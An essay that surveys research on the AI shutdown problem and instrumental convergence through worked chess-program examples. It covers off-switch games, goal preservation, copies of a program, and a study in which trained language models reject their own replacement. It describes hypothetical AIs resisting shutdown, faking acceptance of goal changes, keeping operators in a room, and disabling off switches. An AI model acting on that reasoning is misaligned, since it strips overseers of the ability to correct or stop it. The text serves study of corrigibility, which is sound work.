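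A designer can instead cut the future off at a fixed distance. If the program counts only the next 10 days, V is 60. It stays at 60 if the window moves forward each morning, because the program always has 10 days to lose. If the window closes on a fixed date, V shrinks to zero as that date approaches.

### Agents that count one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, a set number of steps. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back observations and rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all the remaining steps get a reward of 0.

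BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the rewards are final, so power outside the room is useless to it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals. Once an episode is over, BoMAI loses nothing if the operator shuts it down for good, because the next episode's rewards don't count.

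With 20 steps left in the episode and an expected reward of 0.8 for each, BoMAI would lose 16 points if the door opened. This gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room, perhaps by promising that the best part of its answer is still to come. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power inside the box. If the rewards instead ran from −1 to 0 and an open door still scored 0, BoMAI would have a reason to drive the operator out.

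A chess program that counts only the game in progress would be in a similar situation. Suppose it uses AlphaZero's scoring (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and an interrupted game scores 0. In a winning position, the program has a reason to avoid shutdown until the game ends. In a losing position where its expected score is −0.6, shutdown would raise that score to 0. If an interrupted game counts as a loss instead, the program has a reason to finish any game it isn't certain to lose.

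An episode limit works only if the agent believes that nothing after the episode can change its reward. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and its experience may fit two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be what the operator types or the number the computer has stored. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting something in the outside world that alters the stored number after the episode ends.

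Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising hypotheses that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory, so it receives a smaller penalty. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as the penalty increases.

The proof assumes that the harmful hypotheses need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. On a public leaderboard for learning programs, those that performed above the median used more memory in larger environments. Another serious limit is that the theorem's guarantee holds only eventually, so it does not rule out harmful plans early on. Nobody can run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside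 many alternatives.

### Goals that can be completed

Suppose the chess program's utility is 1 if it ever wins a game and 0 if it never does. Until its first win, it has a reason to stay on, because shutdown would eliminate nearly all the utility it can achieve. After the win, its utility is 1 whether it runs or not, so V is zero.

LeCun's point about the coffee robot relied on this and on the goal being one particular cup. If the goal is to bring coffee whenever the owner asks, shutting the robot down after today's cup would stop it from bringing tomorrow's. Similarly, an assistant that finishes one task has completed its final goal only if that goal doesn't include the tasks people will give it next.

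The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a single, limited goal may never be finished from the agent's point of view. The agent may have miscounted or misremembered, so it should never give failure a probability of exactly zero. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his argument, uses the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that it has made ten than by stopping.

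Suppose there is a 0.001 probability that the chess program misread the result of its one apparent win. It can stay on and play until it wins again. If misreadings are independent, the second apparent win lowers the probability that it has never won to one in a million, so staying on was worth about 0.001 of a win. V is then about a millionth of a win, and about a billionth after the third apparent win.

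Bostrom is right that V doesn't reach zero in this case, but its small size doesn't make the program safe. If the utility function counts only the one win, then electricity, the operator's time and the operator's life have no value in it, and even a billionth of a win outweighs them. A very small penalty in the same function would change the result. If the function subtracted 0.0001 of a win for the electricity each game uses, the program would play on after its first win, when another game adds 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, and stop after its second, when another game adds 0.0000006.

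Checking is not always worth more than stopping, because being surer of success doesn't make success more likely. Counting the paperclips changes only the agent's beliefs. It has value if some result would lead the agent to do something that helps.

Suppose an agent must make exactly ten paperclips, is 99.9% sure that it has, and thinks that otherwise there are nine. It can count them with 99% accuracy. If it counts nine, there is still only a 9% probability that one is missing, because a miscount is more likely than a missing paperclip. Adding another would probably make eleven, so the agent should leave them alone. A single count therefore can't change what the agent should do, whatever the result. Two independent counts of nine would raise the probability to about 91%, enough to justify adding a paperclip, so planning to count twice raises the chance of success from 99.9% to about 99.99%.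 But if both counts use the same faulty camera, the second adds no information, and the agent would need a better camera before checking again was worthwhile.

Some goals can't be affected after a certain time. If the program's goal was to win one particular game on 5 March, then by 6 March it has either won or lost, and checking can't change the result. V is then zero, even if the program is unsure whether it won. The same is true of a goal such as "win a game by midnight" once the deadline has passed. Bostrom's reasoning can be taken one step further, though, because the program can't be quite certain that its clock is right. If there is a 0.001 probability that it misread its win and a one-in-a-million probability that midnight hasn't come, V is at most a billionth of a win. V is exactly zero only if the program is certain that the deadline has passed.

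A goal about a lasting state gives an agent a stronger reason to stay switched on than doubt about the count does. Suppose the agent must ensure that ten paperclips are in a box at the end of the year. Somebody might take one in June, so the agent has a reason to stay on and guard the box even if it is certain that all ten are there now.

Another way to end the checking is to change how the agent chooses plans without changing its goal. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure it has built ten, because its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that maximises a utility with an upper limit would keep counting. Shutting down the satisficer at that point leaves its expected utility at 9, so it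 has no reason to resist. It also has no reason to cooperate, because its rule permits any plan that reaches the target. Bostrom warns that the first such plan it thinks of might be the one a maximiser would choose.

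## Checking whether the goal needs this particular system

Suppose the operator wants to shut down the chess program and install a better one on the same machine. The present program expects 6,000 more wins, and the successor could win 9,000. Whether the present program has a reason to resist depends on whether its utility function counts only its own wins or also the successor's. Its designer may never have considered this detail.

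If the function counts "games I win", the successor's wins add nothing, so replacement scores zero like any other shutdown and V is still 6,000. If it counts "games won by any program with my goal", the successor's wins count too, provided it has that goal. Let s be the probability that it does, and assume that a successor without the goal wins no games.

Stay on: 6,000 expected wins

Be replaced: s × 9,000 + (1 − s) × 0 = 9,000s expected wins

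Replacement serves the present program's goal better when s is above 2/3. At s = 0.9, replacement is worth 8,100 wins and V is −2,100, so the program has a reason to help the operator install its successor. At s = 0.5, V is 1,500, and the most the program would give up for the lock on the door is about 395 wins instead of 1,579. The survival argument gives the program a reason to protect itself only as a means to achieving its goal in the future.

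This works only because the successor needs the same machine. If the operator could run both programs on separate machines, shutting down the current program would lose 6,000 wins whatever its successor valued.

A program that is willing to be replaced may still interfere with the replacement. Suppose s = 0.5 and the program could inspect the successor and learn for certain which goal it had. It would hand over to a successor that shared its goal and otherwise stay on, for an expected 0.5 × 9,000 + 0.5 × 6,000 = 7,500 wins. That is 1,500 more than it gets by staying on without inspecting, so it has a reason to delay a shutdown that it might then accept. Once s is above 2/3, each further percentage point adds 90 expected wins, or 15 days of play, so the program also has a reason to influence how the operator builds its successor.

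### Copies and self-sacrifice

In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would break into other machines and copy itself. Whether copying helps the robot depends on whose wins its utility function counts. If the function counts "games I win", the "I" in the copy's function refers to the copy. The two programs therefore have different goals even though they run identical code, and the original gains nothing from the copy's wins.

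Copies that count each other's wins share a goal. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that the loss of any one of them then becomes "less catastrophic". If the goal is to maximize total wins, the loss is smaller only as a proportion of that total. If ten copies on ten machines each expect 6,000 wins, shutting one down removes a tenth of the expected total, but that is still 6,000 wins, so that copy would give up as much for a lock that prevents its shutdown as a program with no copies would.

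Copies do reduce V when any one of them can achieve the goal for all. Suppose the utility is 1 if any copy ever beats a certain grandmaster, and each copy independently has a 0.9 chance of doing so. Shutting down a program with no copies lowers expected utility by 0.9. With one other copy running, the loss is 0.09, and with nine others it is less than a billionth.

V also falls if the operator will put a fresh copy on the same machine, and it would be zero if the copy were equally good and equally committed. Omohundro expected copies to go on preserving themselves because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Even a small difference in certainty can be enough to make the program use the lock. If it is 99.9% sure of its own commitment and 99% sure of the copy's, V is 6,000 × 0.009 = 54 wins. It would then give up to about 14 wins for the lock, which takes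 only 6. It would leave the door open only if the difference were below about 0.4 percentage points.

An exact copy of a program has the same faults as the original, so most reasons for the program to doubt the copy's commitment to the goal are also reasons to doubt its own. Omohundro's explanation works only if the two differ, whether through a copying error, tampering, or what each has learned since the copy was made. The program could reduce the difference by comparing its code with the copy's, and if it found damage in its own code, it would trust the copy more.

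In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that preserving a particular implementation need not matter much to software agents, since they may be able to switch bodies or duplicate themselves exactly. He imagines agents that swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. It might then be better to tell them apart by their final goals, as "teleological threads". Bostrom's picture fits agents that can easily copy themselves and check the copies, while Omohundro's fits agents that can't be sure what another copy will do.

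A shared goal can even require a program to shut itself down. Suppose two programs share a power supply, and each counts the other's wins as its own. The weaker wins 6 games a day, and the stronger would win 8 more a day if it had all the power. By shutting down, the weaker program adds 2 wins a day to the total. It should do so if it is more than 75% sure that the stronger program shares its goal, because 75% of the 8 extra wins equals the 6 it gives up. This example puts numbers on the case in LessWrong Wiki, where the less capable of two systems gives way. A program could also destroy itself to save two equally good copies, giving up 6,000 wins over 1,000 days to keep 12,000.

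Such a program isn't necessarily easier to control. Unlike a program that counted only its own wins, it would have a reason to stop the operator from switching off the stronger program.

### Protecting the goal

A program resists having its goal changed for the same reason that it resists shutdown. In Omohundro's 2013 example, someone tries to change the chess robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers, and the robot resists because it would play less chess. Suppose the robot counts only its own chess wins, and the change would cut them from 6 a day to 3. Over 1,000 days, it would lose 3,000 wins, half as many as it would lose from shutdown, so it would give up half as much to prevent the change. If the change made it play only checkers, it would lose all 6,000 wins and have as much reason to prevent the change as to prevent shutdown, even though it would keep running.

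Some changes to an agent are worse for its goal than shutdown. Omohundro's 2008 talk describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. If it were switched off, it would leave the books alone, so by its original goal it should choose shutdown over this change.

Like Omohundro's defeated system, the chess robot would rather accept a changed goal than be shut down, as long as it would still play some chess, because 3,000 wins are better than none. If refusing leads to shutdown with probability x, and otherwise the robot keeps its goal, refusing gives it an expected 6,000(1 − x) wins, so it accepts only if x is above 0.5. If it could pretend to accept without being caught, it would do better, because it would keep all 6,000 wins. Omohundro's other examples of accepting a changed goal include a poor system that takes payment for adding a marketer's products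 to its goals, and a criminal one that agrees to law-abiding goals to avoid prison.

Bostrom describes keeping one's final goals as an instrumental aim "even more fundamental than survival". He suggests people find this surprising because survival is usually one of their own final goals. Like Omohundro, he allows exceptions. In his example, an agent changes its goals to make its promises credible so that others will trade with it, whereas Omohundro's agent does so to make its threats credible.

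Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents would keep their goals. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. What it does next depends on how it values the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command, which gives it the highest possible value.
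- An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change how it acts. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and foresees the effect. It doesn't type the command, because its future self would stop trying to win.

A realistic agent may rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but Everitt and colleagues proved that whatever policy it switches to, its actions will still be the best by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the earlier proof shows only that one of the best policies leaves the function alone, while their own result covers all of the best policies.

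The theorem concerns changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues add, without a separate proof, that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified function. The chess calculation supports this if the agent would lose fewer wins by resisting than by being corrected.

The paper leaves open whether a hedonistic agent that has set its utility to 1 would care only about surviving or not care about shutdown at all. As with the delivery robot that loses points until its parcel arrives, the answer depends on how the utility function scores the time after shutdown. If it returns 1 only for the steps when the agent is running, V is as large as it can be. If it also returns 1 for every step after shutdown, V is zero.

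*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone. A LessWrong discussion with the same title considers Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. On the paper's account, she is never irrational if she doesn't press it, since she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. A critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and knows that her decision will leave the wall unfinished.

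The critic is right about any system that values a future total. The chess program's present function already counts the wins it would lose if its goal changed. If the timing argument removed this reason to keep its goal, it would also remove the reason to avoid shutdown, since a program that is off has no goal to fail at either. One of the paper's authors says in the discussion that the claim is only that changing goals wouldn't be irrational, not that AI systems will do it. That claim could still hold for systems that don't judge the future by their present goals, which the chess argument doesn't cover.

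### What counts as the system in a language model

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, lacks the obvious boundary of a chess program that runs on one machine with one switch. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in a file. A company can run many copies of that file at once, each handling many conversations, and can later release new models in the same line.

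| What "the system" means | What ends it for good | What could continue its work |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Ending it and deleting its record | A new conversation that starts from notes on the old one |
| A running copy | Stopping the process | Another process using the same weights |
| The stored weights | Deleting every copy of the file | A different model with the same goal |
| A model line | Deleting every version and developing no more | A model from another line |

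Philosophers haven't settled which of these a user talks to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not the abstract model or the hardware running it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers a similar self that begins with a conversation, "flickers into being" each time the user writes, and is dormant in between. But it also reports a language model using "I" for something that extends beyond the conversation.

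For the survival argument, this matters only if the goal refers to the system itself. Suppose a model's goal is that one user gets a finished report. Deleting the conversation might lose the work, but deleting the weights would lose nothing if another model could finish the report equally well from the notes. If the goal is instead to help as many users as possible over ten years, losing one conversation would matter very little, but deleting the weights could be a large loss unless a model at least as good took over.

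What developers tell a model about itself may affect its choices even when that information doesn't matter to its task. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained variants of five openly available models to identify with their weights, their running process ("instance"), their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training texts said what "I" refers to and when it ends, but expressed no wishes or values. Each variant was more likely than the original models to reject a change that would end whatever it identified with. The increase was 52 percentage points for the instance variants and 45 for the weights variants, but only 8 for the goal variants. Most of the variants' responses to other changes became more accepting, so the training hadn't made them resist change in general.

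Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve a plan to end their process, delete their parameters and give their work to another system. The replacement was either an identical model or one that differed in every respect, including its objective.

| Model identifies with | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No trained identity | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
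| Family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 11% | 5% |

The goal variants almost always accepted an identical replacement, which makes them the closest to a chess program that counts wins by any program with its goal. The instance variants resemble a program that counts only "games I win". These similarities are only in the pattern of answers. Both replacements met the task requirements, so a model that valued only completing the task would have had no reason to refuse either. The refusals appear to come from what the models had learned to call "I", which is a different source of resistance from the one Omohundro described.

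Hao and Ho also let the models configure a successor. The original models chose to make it follow the operator in 96% of answers and to train it as their own continuation in 4%. The family, goal and preference variants chose continuation in 43% to 48%. All these figures come from multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each variant only once. One of the original models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision on replacement in only 31% of its responses, which makes the averages for the original models less reliable.

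## Checking what else the system values and what it believes about its operator

The chess program gains about 1,494 expected wins by locking the door instead of doing nothing. Suppose its designer adds a second goal, obedience, by subtracting 2,000 wins from its utility if it disobeys orders by locking the door. Locking the door is then worth 3,694 instead of 5,694. Doing nothing is still worth 4,200, so the program leaves the door open. Any penalty above 1,494 would have the same effect.

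The penalty outweighs the program's reason to resist but doesn't remove it, and that reason can grow. If the hardware will last 2,000 days instead of 1,000, doing nothing gives 8,400 expected wins and locking the door gives 11,394 before the penalty. The gain from locking the door rises to about 2,994, which is more than the penalty of 2,000, so the program locks it.

A more determined operator has a similar effect. With 1,000 days left and a penalty of 2,000, the program obeys when the probability of shutdown is 0.3, but it locks the door once that probability passes about 0.38. If shutdown were otherwise certain, only a penalty above 5,694 would stop it from locking the door. Obedience when shutdown is less likely is therefore weak evidence that the program will obey when shutdown is more likely.

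It also matters which acts the penalty covers. If the program is penalized only for disobeying an order, it can avoid the penalty by locking the door before the operator gives one, or by unplugging its microphone so that it can't hear one.

A designer could instead rule out the trade. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows why adding the value of obeying to the value of the task fails, and proposes giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The program would compare its options by obedience first and count wins only to break ties, so no number of wins could justify disobeying. But real options rarely tie exactly. If the program ranked them by the probability of obeying, it would give up all 6,000 wins to reduce its chance of mishearing an order by one in a million.

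### Several goals at once

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) uses cases like the penalty to make a general objection. The usual argument shows that staying on would help an agent achieve some goal. But an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and what serves one goal need not serve them all taken together. To infer what the agent will do, we must specify its goals, how much weight each one has, and how the agent settles conflicts between them.

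His logic is right, but extra goals don't always weaken the case for staying on. Suppose the chess program also coaches pupils, and its utility function assigns each day's coaching the same value as 2 wins. Its continuation value rises to 8,000, and the gain from locking the door rises to about 1,992. A penalty of 1,500 was enough to deter the program that only played chess, but it is smaller than this new gain. Many benevolent goals have the same effect as coaching, because a system has to be running to help anyone. A goal counts against resistance only if resistance itself would damage it.

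Anyone answering Thorstad therefore has to show that resistance gains more than it loses across the whole set. He also requires anyone who uses the argument to predict an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, to show that this holds even when the agent's own actions would cause the catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. The chess program meets this requirement if it can keep winning games after the catastrophe, but a program that valued its pupils could not.

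### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that, unlike the program considered so far, doesn't know exactly what it values. Its goal is to maximise a human's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

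Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A human who judges perfectly will allow the action only if it is good.

Act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switch off: 0

Defer to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human would prevent an expected harm of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

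If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
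| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that is certain what the human wants gains nothing from asking and loses something if the human might be wrong. Sometimes people want a robot that doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

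Human error doesn't always lead to resistance, either. If the action had only a 0.5 probability of being good, acting would be worth −5 and deferring 5 − 15e. If the human erred more than a third of the time, the robot would switch itself off.

### Why the chess program gains nothing by deferring

For the chess program, the action in question is to keep running. It doesn't know how many games it will win, but it is certain that its utility is the number of wins. Shutdown is worth zero and the number of wins can't be negative, so nothing the operator knows could make shutdown the better choice. Deferring is worth 6,000 wins, the same as carrying on regardless, if the operator would never press the switch, but only 4,200 if he presses it with probability 0.3.

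The operator of a game-playing program may have excellent reasons for switching it off, but they have nothing to do with how many games it would win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of interruption to being struck by lightning. They show that a robot never does better by waiting for a random event than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Their robot gains from deferring to the human because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what it is trying to maximise.

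Uncertainty about results can also give a program a reason to leave its operator the off switch, even if it knows its utility function perfectly, provided some results are worse than shutdown. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as before, running is worth 2,000 points against weak opponents and −2,000 against strong ones. If the program believes that its future opponents are weak with probability 0.8, running is worth 1,200 points on average. An operator who knew whether they were weak or strong, and switched the program off only if they were strong, would raise this to 1,600, so the program does better by leaving him the switch.

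### Mistakes, information and the price of asking

A single error rate makes trivial and disastrous mistakes equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The number β measures how error-prone the human is, with 0 for a perfect judge. If β is 10, the human wrongly stops the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting. If β is 20, the error rates are 38% and 27%, and deferring is worth about 3.9. That is less than acting is worth, so the robot acts without asking.

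A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure of what people want. But the robot is then less useful, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The robot also tends to become less uncertain as it learns, which moves it down the rows of the table. It may be able to learn without the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot might then disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. If the human errs 10% of the time and the robot's own investigation would err only 5% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8 and disabling the switch first is worth 7.4.

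The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

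| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can base her decision only on her version. She refuses on 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the overall value is 1. The overall value rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under this policy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person in half of all cases, and she is better off as a result.

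If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for a value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer. But in some games, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information, makes the assistant defer less.

They also assume, as in the original game, that asking loses the robot nothing. A robot that is 99% sure of its action gains only 0.2 by asking a perfect judge, so it will act without asking if the delay would lose it more than that.

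### When the robot is wrong about what people want

All these robots have the right model of human preferences, even if they are unsure of the details. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets the model wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot infers a human's values from their actions.

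In Carey's example, a safe route is worth 1 to the human, and a risky route is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it believes the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. It takes that route whatever the human advises. If it meets a shutdown button on the way, it ignores an order to stop, because shutdown is worth 0 and both values it considers possible are higher.

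The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but only between two good outcomes. Like the program that counts wins, it has no reason to accept being switched off. In 5% of cases it loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No step in the game is worth more than 2 points, so the human can expect an overall loss whatever orders she gives.

The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the robot's beliefs about human preferences are correct given its evidence. Carey points out that people need an off switch mainly when an assumption like this has failed. When he hard-codes the robot to stop on command, the human can expect a gain of 0.9 by ordering the safe route and then shutdown. But a faulty robot takes a path around the button if it can. He therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system,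 and that the system has no incentive to remove.

Checking how well the robot predicts people may not expose the fault. Another proposal has the robot follow human instructions for a trial period, then defer permanently if it predicted those instructions badly. Carey imagines a robot whose programming treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts its instructions perfectly, passes the trial, and then always performs the bad action, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

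Deference can fail even without a programming error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind the original result: the robot maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and has perfect access to the human's preferences.

The first two assumptions matter because they guarantee that an agent never expects free information to make it worse off. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn something, because evidence can mislead. Designers might want such caution in a robot, since many people share it. The second assumption can fail because updating by the rules of probability can take more computation than any real machine can manage. A robot that knows it may make mistakes in updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

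Neth challenges the third assumption with the example of an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 on average if she always answers correctly, because she turns down the 10% of cases in which she wouldn't like the hotel. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, booking without asking is worth more on average.

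Rob would still be willing to hear her answer. With ε at 2%, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. A system that asks for permission and seems interested in the reply may therefore have no reason to act on it.

People can also send misleading signals without mishearing or deceit. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has to choose between two options that she can't compare. If she chooses one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a robot that assumes she can rank all her options will conclude that she makes mistakes, and will trust her less when she tries to switch it off. They prove that when a human sometimes errs, the robot must explicitly represent its uncertainty about her utility, rather than rely on a single best guess, if it is to stay under her supervision.

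Neth grants that a robot might defer in nearly all cases, but a single failure could be irreversible. His example is most worrying for robots that are confident and wrong. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences exactly. If signals can mislead, designers have to give the robot sensible initial beliefs about those preferences instead, which Neth suspects is just as hard.

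### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad thinks critics of deference underrate the information a shutdown request gives the system. He is responding to *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024), whose theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody has asked it to. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told.

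One reason for the change is that a request to stop is evidence that the action is bad. In the earlier example, the robot thought its action had a 0.2 probability of being bad. If it believes that the human errs 10% of the time, an order to stop raises that probability to about 0.69. Going ahead is then worth about −10.8, so the robot stops. If it believes that she errs 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.27, going ahead is still worth about 1.8, and the robot ignores her. The robot again starts ignoring her when it believes her error rate is above 1/3.

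The operator's request to stop can matter a great deal even when danger is very unlikely. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that it will cause a catastrophe worth −10,000. Before any request, continuing is worth about 9. Suppose also that the operator would ask the system to stop in 90% of catastrophic cases and 1% of harmless ones. After a request, the probability of catastrophe is still below 1%, but continuing is now worth about −79, so the system has good reason to shut down.

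This depends on the operator not asking too often. If he also asks in 30% of harmless cases, say for routine maintenance, a request raises the probability of catastrophe only to about 0.0003. Continuing is then worth about 7, so the request does not give the system enough reason to stop. Thorstad suggests letting people express how concerned they are, which would help a system tell an emergency from maintenance.

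*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL system is guaranteed to respect a shutdown request. Two of the conditions are that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the system knows what the human has observed. These conditions are strict, but a system can have a good reason to stop in a particular case even if some of them don't hold. It needs to believe that the operator often notices dangers it has missed, and its utility function has to count those dangers as losses.

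A shutdown for routine maintenance doesn't indicate danger, so the system can't count danger as a reason to stop. Thorstad's other reason still applies, because an agent that values respect for people's wishes distinguishes continuing after being told to stop from continuing when no one has asked it to stop. Like the penalty for disobedience, the effect of this preference depends on its weight relative to the system's other goals.

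Thorstad says that to reject both reasons, his opponents would have to argue that advanced agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. Carey's faulty robot is an example of a confused agent, and its designers don't have to intend the confusion. The chess program is an example of an unconcerned one. Its utility function can't register any danger that a request to stop might signal, but the program can infer from the request that the operator is probably about to press the switch. If the request raises the program's estimate of that probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the most it would give up for the lock rises from about 1,579 wins to about 5,368.

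## Counting the goals for which staying on is best

Even if nobody knows a system's utility function, an investigator can ask how many of its possible utility functions favour staying on. If nearly all of them do, a reasonable first prediction is that the system will avoid shutdown. In this way, instrumental convergence extends the argument from one program to most goals. But "most" is hard to define when there are infinitely many possible goals.

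### Shutdown as one state among many

Russell's coffee robot acts in a Markov decision process. Apart from the rewards, the process consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. These don't depend on the rewards, so an investigator can vary the agent's goal without changing what the agent can do.

Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which no action can take the agent out of. Once there, the agent collects that state's reward at every later step, and the reward may be high or low.

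Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. It maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, including the time after shutdown, so only the state it settles in matters. The ten rewards are unknown, so we draw each one independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have a probability of zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best with probability 9/10, because the agent stays on in nine of the ten states.

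If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, shutdown is best in 1 case in n, where n is the number of states. That is 0.1% of cases with a thousand states but 50% with two. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

### What the agent can do from each state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of count to environments where agents can also move in cycles. Its small example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can never come back. Past its entrance, each room has a lower and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but whenever it visits the upper state, it must return to the lower one at the next step.

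A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying somewhere forever counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits.

| Starting from | Policy | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Any | 10 to shutdown |
| Lower left | Stay | 10 to lower left |
| Lower left | Alternate | 5.26 to lower left, 4.74 to upper left |
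| Lower right | Stay | 10 to lower right |
| Lower right | Alternate | 5.26 to lower right, 4.74 to upper right |
| Lower right | Move up and stay | 1 to lower right, 9 to upper right |

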